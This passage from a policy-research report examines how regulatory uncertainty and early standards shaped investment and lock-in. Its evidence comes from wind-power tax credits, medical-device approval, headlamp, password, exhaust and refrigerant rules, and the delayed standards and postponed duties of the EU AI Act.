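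Ishii and Yan cannot fully separate the effect of certainty from the effect of profit, because a reform law both ended the uncertainty about reform and gave independent producers a market to sell in. They fitted three models of the investment decision to data on 20 large independent producers, and the estimated effect of reform laws on the cost of investing depended on whether the model included the value of waiting. Studies of new laws therefore need care, because in a simple before-and-after comparison, the backlog of delayed projects that Stokey's model predicts would look like an effect of the law.

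### A tax credit that kept expiring

Uncertainty about the US tax credit for wind power sped up investment instead of delaying it. Since 1992 the government has given wind farms a credit for each unit of electricity they produce in their first ten years. Congress enacted the credit for short periods and often renewed it late. A farm had to start production before the deadline to qualify, but then kept the credit for the full ten years. The credit therefore worked like the insecure grant in the theory of waiting, where a firm that delays may lose the money.

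Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, found that wind farms opened in clusters just before the deadlines, especially in 2012. Meanwhile, turbines were quickly becoming cheaper and more productive. Chen estimated from the timing of investment that developers planning in 2011 saw only about a 30% chance of renewal. Without the credit, about 22% of wind farms would have made no profit, and the others would have earned about half as much on average. Chen then simulated what developers would have done if they had been sure of renewal.

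| Outcome | Change if developers had been sure of renewal |
|---|---|
| New wind farms in 2011 | −52.7% |
| New wind farms per year, 2012–2018 | +24.1% on average |
| Total number of wind farms | About the same |
| Total capacity | +6.3% |
| Total output | +8.7% |
| Net benefit to society | +28.9%, or $5.9 billion |

The farms that would have delayed would have opened about three and a half years later, with better turbines. Society would have lost some early reductions in carbon emissions, but the better turbines would have more than made up for them. The rush also reduced demand for later farms with better turbines, because the utilities furthest from meeting their state mandates had already signed long contracts with early farms that had old ones.

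For the investment claim, this means that more early spending is not necessarily a success. For the lock-in claim, it shows that a deadline can lock in an immature technology without prescribing a technical standard. No farm used an old turbine because others did or because the law required it. Wind farms typically operate for around 30 years, so a turbine chosen to meet a deadline stays in use long after the deadline has passed. A later change eased the problem by letting farms start production up to two years, and then up to four, after the credit expired.

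Chen also separated the two effects that the lawsuit had combined. In another simulation, developers learn whether the credit will be renewed before they decide whether to build, but the average chance of renewal stays the same. Learning earlier produced only 14% of the gain from guaranteeing renewal. The other 86% came from making renewal more likely. By this estimate, a government that merely announced its decision earlier would solve only a small part of the problem.

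These results come from simulations that depend on how Chen inferred developers' beliefs. Chen assumes that developers were sure of renewal in the later years and that building costs otherwise changed smoothly, so anything else that made 2011 unusual would look like fear of expiry. Chen also assumes that when the credit lapsed, developers expected it never to return, which may overstate their pessimism.

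### When doubt and stricter enforcement coincide

Several economists have measured economy-wide uncertainty by counting newspaper articles. *Environmental Policy Uncertainty* (Palikhe, Schaur and Sims, 2024) counted articles that combined environmental terms with the words "uncertain" and "uncertainty". When the count rose, companies in industries sensitive to environmental policy invested less. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach for climate policy and found that investment and research spending fell more at companies more exposed to climate change.

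These results concern investment and research in general, but pollution control can move in the other direction. Brooke Wang found that US companies that release toxic pollution adopted more technology to reduce it when uncertainty about climate policy rose, contrary to the theory that companies wait when policy is uncertain. Their pollution fell, and production did not fall enough to explain the drop. The companies also became more likely to receive penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency, and institutional investors reduced their holdings in them.

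These companies may have acted because they expected stricter enforcement. News about uncertain policy often appears when a government is considering tougher rules, and a company that expects more inspections has a reason to clean up before the details are settled. Companies may also have been trying to prevent regulation, as in Maxwell and colleagues' models of voluntary investment. Total investment could therefore fall while spending on safety rises, and a study that measured only the total would miss the rise.

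*Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment* (Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, 2023) avoids some of this difficulty by studying uncertainty caused by the weather. In China, weather affects a city's air pollution, which in turn affects how the government distributes environmental subsidies. Neither companies nor officials can control the weather, so the resulting uncertainty does not reflect a plan to tighten the rules. Where weather made subsidies less predictable, companies spent less on green research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer research staff. The finding is useful because it covers people and research as well as equipment. But it concerns uncertainty about subsidies, whereas the usual question in AI policy is whether a company will face a duty.

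### Unclear requirements for medical devices

Even when a rule is certain to apply, a firm may not know what evidence will satisfy it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, examined how long the US Food and Drug Administration took to approve medical devices, using 30 years of the agency's data, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The first company to bring a new kind of device to market waited 34%, or 7.2 months, longer than those that followed, which implies waits of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for later ones. Stern roughly estimated that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

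In its account of Stern's study, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* gives two possible reasons for the longer wait. The agency may not understand how an unfamiliar technology works in the body, or it may not have said what an application should contain and how to present it. Stern found that approval times depended little on the technology's novelty but fell meaningfully once the agency published objective guidelines. This suggests that unclear requirements caused more of the delay than unfamiliar science.

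For the investment claim, the result supports telling companies what evidence to submit, which a government can do without making the underlying rule stricter. It also suggests why a company might let a rival go first, since the pioneer is delayed while the agency learns and later entrants benefit from what it has learned. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, probably because they could least afford the delay. Earlier studies had found that early entrants had a regulatory advantage in drugs, so being first does not always bring a penalty.

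The study's main weakness is that the agency did not choose at random which devices would get guidelines. It may have written them first for devices it already understood well, and approvals for those devices might have sped up without guidelines. The study also measures approval speed but not whether the guidelines required the right evidence. If an agency wrote its guidelines around the first product it saw, it could speed up approval of similar products while making a different and safer design harder to approve.

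### How managers react to news of AI rules

The closest experiment to AI policy tested companies that use AI. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than a thousand US managers and randomly showed some of them information about regulation. As Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* describes, there were four versions:

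- a proposed general law that would make large firms assess their own AI systems
- action by the agency responsible for the manager's industry
- existing law on matters such as accidents, employment and civil rights
- a data privacy law like California's

All four versions made managers rate safety as more important than a comparison group did, and reduced the number of business processes in which they planned to use AI, which averaged about 3.4 across the survey. None made managers more concerned about job losses. The conflict between ethical concern and adoption was sharper in smaller firms but did not appear in the automotive and transport industries.

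Managers also divided a hypothetical AI budget among six categories. The three versions other than the privacy law increased the share for AI strategy by two to three percentage points, from an average of about 15%. Most of the increase was taken from the shares for training employees and buying AI products. Managers also planned to hire more managers, but no more technical staff. This looks closer to compliance spending than to safety investment, although a better strategy might include deciding not to use AI where it is dangerous. The budget had no category for safety, so the experiment cannot show whether spending on it would rise.

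Random assignment gives the study an advantage over the comparisons of power plants, since the groups should differ only in what they read. But the study measured intentions, and managers can shift an imaginary budget without consequences. It also did not vary how certain or how strict a rule was. The reminder about existing law contained no information about new commitments, yet it too reduced managers' plans to use AI. Their answers may therefore reflect sudden attention to legal risk, which could fade once they returned to work.

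Companies that develop AI might react differently, but the experiment did not test this. Brookings suggests that regulation could slow adoption by customers while encouraging developers to invest in areas they had neglected. A hospital worried about accidents, for example, might demand safer products before buying any.

### Standards and regulation in uncertain markets

There is less evidence on the lock-in claim, because few statistical studies follow a technical standard long enough to show whether a better one replaces it. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) instead uses a German survey of companies to compare how formal standards and regulation relate to innovation efficiency, broadly, how much innovation a company gets from its efforts.

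Regulation was associated with higher efficiency in markets with little uncertainty and lower efficiency in highly uncertain ones. Formal standards showed the opposite pattern. Blind and colleagues explain the difference by who has information and who can influence the rules. One plausible reading is that regulators know too little about a changing market to write good requirements, while companies can pool their knowledge in a standards committee. In a settled market, regulators have had time to learn, and established companies may use the committee to protect their own methods.

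If the pattern held for AI, it would favour voluntary standards over detailed regulation while the technology is changing quickly. The EU's harmonised standards, which are voluntary but legally favoured, fall between the two. The results are also associations in survey data, so they may have other explanations. Companies that innovate efficiently may be more likely to join standards committees, and governments may regulate industries that already have other problems.

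*Standards and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam, 2025), a later evidence review for the Innovation and Research Caucus, a British research group, is inconsistent on the same question. Its main text repeats the finding that standards can reduce efficiency in stable markets and help companies cope with uncertain ones. But its executive summary says that standards promote gradual improvement in mature industries and may restrict radical innovation and efficiency in volatile markets. The summary's claim about radical innovation is compatible with the main text, since a standard can help companies refine a product while discouraging them from replacing it. But its claim about efficiency conflicts with the main text, and the German survey supports the main text.

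The review also notes that most research covers mature industries and looks at one type of standard at a time. This limits how far the research applies to AI, where companies still disagree about what to measure. The review reports that companies that put more effort into standards sometimes patent and publish less. AI safety might face a similar trade-off, because the people best able to write a good safety standard are often the researchers who could be developing a better test.

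However, a standard could help companies develop products efficiently but fail to make them safe because it measures the wrong danger. The German study is therefore relevant to whether early standards slow innovation, but it provides little evidence about whether an immature safety standard would persist.

### From power plants to AI laboratories

An AI laboratory's safety spending goes mostly to staff, software and computing time, which it can largely put to other uses. Uncertainty about rules should therefore delay this spending less than it delayed investment in scrubbers. Custom chip circuitry and highly secure data centres are more like scrubbers because they are harder to repurpose.

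Uncertainty can still reduce flexible spending. In China, unpredictable subsidies reduced research staff as well as research budgets. A good safety team takes time to recruit and train, so a laboratory that closes one cannot quickly rebuild it. Uncertainty about a rule might also change what a laboratory buys more than how much it spends. Just as power plants bought cleaner coal, a laboratory might hire outside testers for a few months or filter its model's answers while putting off work that would make the model itself safer.

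Laboratories also resemble the Texas plants that sold power on the open market, since no regulator guarantees that customers will pay for their safety spending. This suggests that laboratories would respond more strongly to uncertainty than a typical utility. Competition could weaken this response if a laboratory expected customers to prefer a safer product. The power studies offer little guidance on this, because a household gets the same use from electricity whether the plant is clean or dirty.

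AI development also moves faster than the power industry. The court took about three and a half years to decide whether the pollution rule applied in the three states, and the same plants were still operating at the end. An AI developer would probably release several generations of models in that time. Delay could be more harmful in AI, because each generation would reach the public before the company had made the investment. However, a test that a laboratory rushed to finish might be out of date within a year or two, while a wind farm keeps its turbines for decades. A bad early choice should therefore do less lasting damage in AI testing than in wind power, unless a law keeps the test in use.

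Most of the numbers do not apply to AI. The 12-point gap in scrubbers reflects the price of permits and coal, and the $5.9 billion loss reflects how fast turbines improved. Fabrizio's result may be more applicable because it concerns how companies judge a government, and AI developers can look at a state's record just as power companies did. Stern's finding about guidelines also seems relevant wherever a company must convince an official that a new product is safe. These two findings suggest the direction of the effect for AI but not its size.

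Repeating these studies on AI laboratories would be difficult. Dorsey had continuous emissions data from more than a thousand boilers. There are only a few frontier developers, and one of them can be important enough to influence the rule, which an ordinary power plant could not do alone. No instrument measures the danger an AI model poses the way a monitor measures emissions. Researchers could track hiring of safety staff or the computing power devoted to safety tests, but companies would first have to define these categories in the same way and publish the figures regularly.

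## Past cases of rules written before the technology settled

Histories of the rules on car headlamps, passwords, car exhaust and refrigerants cover the decades that most statistical studies miss. They show what companies did after a government set a rule, and how long officials took to correct it.

### Headlamps: a good design that nobody could change

A sealed-beam headlamp combines the lens, reflector and filament in one closed unit, which the owner replaces whole. Owners of earlier lamps had to open the housing to change a bulb, which let in moisture and dirt that dimmed the light, according to The Autopian's *All Cars In The U.S. Used To Have Round Sealed Beam Headlights*. US carmakers agreed in 1940 to use a round seven-inch sealed beam on all their cars.

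In 1968 a US federal headlight standard replaced a mixture of state laws and industry norms. At that time a car could have either two 7-inch or four 5¾-inch round sealed beams. According to *The Sealed-beam Headlight and North American Citroëns*, on the enthusiasts' site Citroënvie, the standard at first copied what carmakers were already doing. The vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2007), later confirmed that the standard included requirements taken from the Society of Automotive Engineers.

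Drivers had already relied on sealed beams for 28 years, so this standard was not immature. It became a problem because it specified the equipment, and lamps kept improving. European manufacturers were shaping their own reflectors and fitting separate bulbs. *Q&A 2020 No. 1* (2020), from the collectors' magazine Old Cars Weekly, states that European lamps performed better on the road.

US regulators allowed new headlight designs one at a time. They permitted rectangular sealed beams in 1975, according to the car website Junkyard Mob's *Early Headlights*, though Old Cars Weekly dates their appearance to around 1980. Further amendments allowed sealed beams with brighter halogen bulbs. The engineering paper *Halogen Sealed Beam Headlamps* reports that carmakers fitted these to many 1979 models. Junkyard Mob also reports that Ford petitioned in 1981 for replaceable bulbs in lamps of any size,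 and that regulators agreed in 1983. That was 15 years after the federal standard and 43 years after the carmakers' agreement.

Even then, a new type of lamp needed new permission. After a petition from the German supplier Bosch, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices and Associated Equipment* (1994) proposed allowing replaceable lenses on certain headlamps. A year later, NHTSA's *Replaceable Light Source Information* (1995) proposed allowing high-intensity discharge lights in replaceable-bulb lamps, although the agency already allowed them in another type of lamp.

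Carmakers knew exactly which lamps to fit, but this certainty gave them no reason to develop a better one for the US market. The case meets most of the test for lock-in, because the law kept out a known alternative. Evidence of how much safety drivers lost is missing. The regulator gave a reason other than safety for the 1983 change. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, Berndt (1984) told the lamp maker Hella that the agency wanted to give carmakers more freedom in designing the front of the car.

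### Passwords: a target with a faulty measure

Early US guidance on passwords specified the result they had to achieve. In December 2003 the White House budget office called for technical guidance on checking the identity of people who use government services online, and the US standards agency issued it the next year (NIST, 2004). At the lowest of four security levels, an attacker could have no more than one chance in 1,024 of guessing a password during its lifetime, according to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005). At the next level the limit was one in 16,384.

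Agencies calculated these odds from the system's rules and from the password's entropy, an estimate of how hard it is to guess. Entropy is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A password with 24 bits is as hard to guess as a random choice among 16.8 million possibilities, so an attacker can make 16,384 guesses before the odds reach one in 1,024. If the system allows 180 guesses a day, that takes 91 days, so requiring new passwords every 90 days keeps the agency within the limit. Requiring capitals, digits and symbols also helps, because it raises the estimated entropy.

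The calculation fails because people do not choose passwords at random. If 1% of users pick the same obvious password, an attacker's first guess at any account has a 1% chance of success, about ten times the lifetime limit. Users who must include three digits often add "123" to a weak password, and users who must keep changing their passwords choose predictable ones. NIST now acknowledges that the entropy of passwords people choose is hard to estimate, and treats length as a primary factor instead. It also points out that complexity does not protect a password when someone is tricked into revealing it.

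The guidance was therefore an immature standard, yet many government bodies and companies based their own policies on it. A revision in December 2011 lengthened the document from 54 to 109 pages, but Mark Rank, who managed identity systems at a US university, told a mailing list that the appendix on password strength "looked unchanged to me" (Rank (2011), in *Password scheme design tool*).

NIST reversed its password advice in two steps. The 2017 edition said that organisations "should not" impose rules about which types of character a password must contain, and the 2025 edition changed this to "shall not", according to a comparison by the website Rolling Thunder Security. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST, 2025) uses "should not" to discourage a practice and "shall not" to forbid it. The 2025 edition also forbids making users change their passwords regularly, unless there is evidence that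 someone has stolen the password. It requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection, and a check against a list of common or stolen passwords.

NIST took 13 years to advise against password complexity rules and 21 to forbid them, even though it could revise its guidance without a vote in Congress. One likely reason is that nobody had a strong interest in pushing for a change. The rules annoyed millions of users a little, whereas a headlamp maker could lose a whole market. Organisations that had copied the old rules into their policies and contracts also had to change those themselves after NIST reversed its guidance.

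### Car exhaust: a target beyond existing technology

In 1970 the US Congress set limits on car exhaust that no existing technology could meet. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls this kind of performance standard technology-forcing regulation. Carmakers had to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later.

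Earlier law had tied emission limits to what was already feasible, which gave carmakers little reason to develop better pollution controls. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) quoted a cabinet secretary's 1967 testimony that progress had tended to "meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

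Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the 1975 limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available. One senator called this a "realistic escape hatch". Several carmakers applied for a postponement in the spring of 1972. Only one of about 500 test cars met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the postponement because he predicted the technology would be ready in time. In February 1973 the court told him to reconsider.

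His second decision, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975. For most of the country, these were about half the 1974 limits. In California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, they were strict enough to require catalytic converters, devices that burn off pollutants in the exhaust. That way, carmakers would learn to mass-produce converters without risking a shutdown of the whole industry. Time reported that even the interim limits "dismayed" the chairman of General Motors.

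By then, according to the Senate committee's record, the companies had committed themselves to plants and tooling while engineers were still designing the converter. Six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles; three met the original limits and two came close. The EPA expected a 1975 car with a converter to cost about $160 more than a 1973 model. At ten million cars a year, all with converters, that would be $1.6 billion annually. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that almost all carmakers installed converters in 1975 and a more advanced type between 1979 and 1981.

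The original deadlines slipped by much more than one year. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, record that Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. But the national interim limits for 1975 already required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions more than 80% below those of an uncontrolled car.

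### Did carmakers believe the threat?

If the large carmakers had missed the 1975 limits, the EPA could in theory have stopped them from selling cars. Leventhal wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one in seven American jobs depended on the car. The law's main sponsor expected Congress to step in first. The example of the three unprepared developers involves the same problem on a smaller scale.

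George Allen, an EPA official, argued for keeping the limits anyway. He reasoned that the agency could relax them later if nobody could comply, but probably could not restore them if it suspended them too soon. Leventhal objected that relaxing them late would punish the most advanced company. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cleaner cars of the time drove less well. If Ford prepared for the strict limits and the government then relaxed them to what General Motors could meet, Ford's cars would drive worse than its rival's. A company that expected this would have reason not to get ahead of its competitors on emissions.

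Carmakers invested despite these doubts. One explanation, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, is that the EPA could not grant long delays without Congress. NHTSA, which could delay its own rules, had less success when it ordered the same companies to install airbags or similar protection by 1973. In 1971 it accepted Ford's alternative, a device that stopped a car from starting until people buckled their seat belts. General Motors had ordered 100,000 airbag sensor systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 before giving up.

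Lee and colleagues think this explanation pays too little attention to the technology, since carmakers and their suppliers had to develop each system together. Demand probably mattered too, because airbags returned in the late 1980s largely when customers became willing to pay for safety. The California requirement may also have been more believable than a national one, since excluding a company from a tenth of the market would not have closed it down.

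Patents offer a rough check on whether regulation encouraged research. Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 successful applications for emission-control patents from 1968 to 1998. The number rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when emission limits barely changed, and rose again in the 1990s. But safety patents followed a similar pattern even though the airbag rule had failed. Patents therefore show that companies were doing research, but not that a rule was working.

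Companies also valued stable rules. Johnson writes that in the 1970s even the affected companies wanted the government to settle on regulations, because uncertainty could threaten them more than the rules did. In the 1990s carmakers voluntarily accepted stricter limits than federal law required, in return for a promise of stability and closer agreement between federal and Californian standards. This is good evidence for the investment claim, although the basic technology had by then been in use for two decades.

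### Refrigerants: a substitute with a different harm

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the propellant in many spray cans, damage the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most sprays in 1978. Lee and colleagues credit restrictions on CFC sprays with prompting new propellants and pump sprays that were cheaper than the systems they replaced.

Refrigerants were harder to replace, because the likely substitutes cost more and nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont, the largest producer, shelved its search for substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, as governments negotiated a treaty. That treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, committed them to halve CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end both by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Chemical companies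 built plants to make hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer.

But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the most common one, HFC-134a, causes roughly 1,400 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments agreed to limit HFCs through the Kigali Amendment, which requires richer countries to cut them by 85% by 2036. Companies that had redesigned their equipment to avoid CFCs had to redesign it again.

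Choosing HFCs was not necessarily a mistake. The main CFC in refrigerators causes more than seven times as much warming per tonne as HFC-134a, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But the treaty covered only damage to ozone, so it gave companies no reason to pay for a substitute that caused less warming.

The treaty's procedure helps explain why governments tightened the CFC limits within three years but took 29 to limit HFCs. Members can decide to speed up cuts to a chemical the treaty already covers, and that decision binds them all. Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. India and several other developing countries also argued for years that HFCs belonged under the UN climate treaty instead.

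### The cases compared

| | Headlamps | Passwords | Car exhaust | Refrigerants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule fixed | A method: round sealed beams of set sizes | A result (the odds of a correct guess), with a formula that favoured certain methods | A result: grams of pollutant per mile | A result: less production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals |
| Maturity of the technique | In use for 28 years | Formula lacked good evidence | No test car had met the limits for 50,000 miles | Substitutes known but not mass-produced |
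| Did investment follow? | Little reason to develop other lamps for the US | Organisations changed their policies, with doubtful gains in security | Yes, in catalytic converters | Yes, in HFCs |
| Time to correction | 15 years to allow replaceable bulbs | 13 years to advise against complexity rules, 21 to forbid them | Deadlines moved by five to six years | 29 years to agree limits on HFCs |
| Who resisted? | Federal regulators, by one account | No organised opponent, but many copied policies | Carmakers opposed the targets | Some developing countries opposed limits on HFCs |

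Companies invested in new technology when a rule set a deadline and required more than current products could deliver. The headlamp standard was just as certain but required nothing new. These cases support the claim that regulatory commitments encourage investment, but only for rules that are ambitious as well as credible.

The headlamp case fits the lock-in claim best, but requiring a specific result did not always prevent mistakes. The password guidance used a poor measure of the danger, and the ozone treaty left out a second danger. Anyone who recommends performance standards for AI must therefore explain how regulators will measure the result.

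How long a correction took is better explained by whether the law included its own review than by the technique's maturity alone. The sealed beam was the most mature of these techniques, yet its rule stayed in place for 15 years, while Congress repeatedly adjusted the exhaust limits. The exhaust law required the National Academy of Sciences to study whether the limits were feasible, and gave the EPA 60 days to decide on a request for delay. Carmakers also had a strong motive to request a delay. This kind of review is more likely to correct rules that cost companies too much than rules that protect the public too little, because companies are better placed to complain.

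The EPA also had to find out what was feasible. A 1969 legal settlement barred carmakers from sharing emissions research, and Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this created an information vacuum. The agency's hearings and technical assessments between 1972 and 1975 helped fill it, so setting a target early produced knowledge regulators lacked when Congress wrote the law.

### How far four cases can be trusted

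Four well-known cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. People remember the headlamp rule because it went wrong, and few write histories of early standards that worked and drew no complaints. Dramatic successes, such as the catalytic converter, also attract more attention than modest ones. Three of the four cases come from the United States, where courts and petitions play a large role in changing rules.

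Nobody can observe what would have happened without these rules. Johnson thinks carmakers probably would not have tackled pollution without regulation, and their record before 1970 supports this. But California was already setting its own limits and might have forced the same technology more slowly. Europe offers a partial comparison for headlamps, because manufacturers there developed other designs under less restrictive rules. The ozone treaty has no such comparison because almost every country joined it.

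A larger sample gives a more favourable picture of early standards. In *Do pre-existing standards and regulations hamper or stimulate the development and diffusion*, Ortt and Egyedi examined fifty radically new products introduced since 1850. Where usable standards and regulations already existed in the industry, products moved faster from first sale to large-scale production, a stage that lasts about a decade on average. The rules had no clear effect on the earlier stage between invention and first sale. However, these rules were general and predated the products, like the telephone network standards on which text messaging was built. Ortt and Egyedi measured how fast products spread, so their results do not show whether early rules made the products safer.

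## The EU AI Act: binding dates set before the standards existed

The EU's AI Act, like the US exhaust limits of 1970, set a deadline before anyone knew how to meet it. Engineers in the 1970s could at least measure grams of pollutant per mile, but when the EU published the AI Act in July 2024, there was no agreed way to measure the accuracy, robustness and effective human oversight it requires.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and make sure people can oversee the system. The law states these duties in general terms, and legislators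 expected harmonised standards to supply the detail. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, whether or not the standards were ready.

### Why the standards came late

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked them for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the law was final. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed the first deadline, April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and set a new deadline of August, which they also missed.

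Some of the delay came from a decision to write European standards instead of adopting international ones. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the committee JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". The European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act suggests that the committee's reasoning had some basis. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that "risk" means fundamentally different things in the international standard and the Act.

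Measurement was another obstacle. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the standards process, lists setting thresholds among the main challenges, along with the timetable, the mix of interests involved and the cost.

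Many thresholds also involve value judgements. Suppose an agency uses AI to screen 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. One setting catches 900 frauds but flags 5% of honest claims, or 4,950 people. A more cautious setting flags only 1% of honest claims, or 990 people, but catches 600 frauds. Engineers can measure these rates but have no technical basis for deciding how many false accusations are acceptable for each fraud caught. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose risk-scoring algorithm helped it wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate.

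The Act's duties can also conflict. For example, the most accurate system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee, and the Act leaves that problem to the standards. Just Security adds that few people know both the law and the engineering well enough to solve it.

### One standard by October 2026

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to make standards available sooner. The committee could skip the final vote if a draft got a positive response in the public enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment on it. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee would address those comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. A fault reported during the enquiry can therefore remain in the first published version.

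The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was ten weeks after the original start date for the listed uses. The standard covers the quality management system that providers must have, including governance, documentation and control over a product's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its role when it says the standard "changes everything". A committee can specify such procedures without agreeing on how accurate a system must be, which may be one reason this standard came first.

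The other harmonised standards were still in development. In *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC expected the risk-management standard to enter public enquiry soon after November 2025, but the German standards body DIN (2026) did not open its enquiry on the draft until 11 September 2026. EN 18286 took about eleven months from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would be ready in about August 2027, less than four months before the new start date for the listed uses.

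JTC 21's document count overstates its progress. According to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, the committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, but the published ones include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists and a report on environmentally sustainable AI.

### The postponement

The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have started. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

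The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to late standards and other guidance, and to member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities. Keeping the original date risked a large increase in the cost of implementation. Other parts of the Act still took effect in August 2026, including a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

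The delay also enlarged an existing exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For other systems, the delay gives companies 16 more months to launch products that can escape the duties. Like the wind-power deadlines, the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then keep the old design. It could even discourage safety improvements, because a large enough redesign would bring the whole system under the Act.

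### A fixed date or one tied to the standards

The new dates first appeared in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) as the latest dates on which the duties could begin. The Commission wanted the duties to start earlier if it decided that companies had enough support to comply. Both Parliament and the Council rejected tying the start date to that decision, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

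| | Commission's proposal | Regulation adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Start for listed uses | 6 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| Start for regulated products | 12 months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | 2 August 2028 |
| Support arrives early | Duties start early | Duties start on the fixed date |
| Support is still missing on the last date | Duties start anyway | Duties start anyway |

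The duties were only loosely tied to the standards. The Commission could have counted its own guidelines as adequate support, so the duties might have started without a full set of standards. They would also have started on the last date even if no support existed. The link could therefore only make the duties start before that date, and for the listed uses this required a decision before 2 June 2027.

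Fixed dates give companies more certainty. The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) said the link aimed to provide legal certainty, but noted that it was unclear when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide. Under the link, a company could have had only six months' notice, compared with 16 under the final regulation. The disadvantage of fixed dates is that the public must wait for the duties to apply even if the standards arrive early. If the Commission had confirmed adequate support on 1 January 2027, the link would have started the duties for the listed uses on 1 July, five months before the fixed date.

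Neither a fixed date nor a date linked to the completion of the standards guarantees good standards. A fixed date puts pressure on the committee to publish in time, even if the standards are immature. A linked date would have reduced that pressure but given companies on the committee a reason to work slowly, since finishing the standards would have started their own duties. Under a fixed date, slow work leaves companies without a presumption of conformity when the duties begin, which discourages delay unless they expect another postponement.

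The Commission did not publish an impact assessment of the proposal, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But Parliament and the Council had at least two options, and they chose one the Commission had not proposed.

### Companies that prepared on time

A company that was ready by 2 August 2026 paid for its preparations 16 months earlier than it needed to. If it spent 100 and could have earned 10% a year on that money, the delay cost it about 14. The 100 itself is not lost, because the duties are still due to apply.

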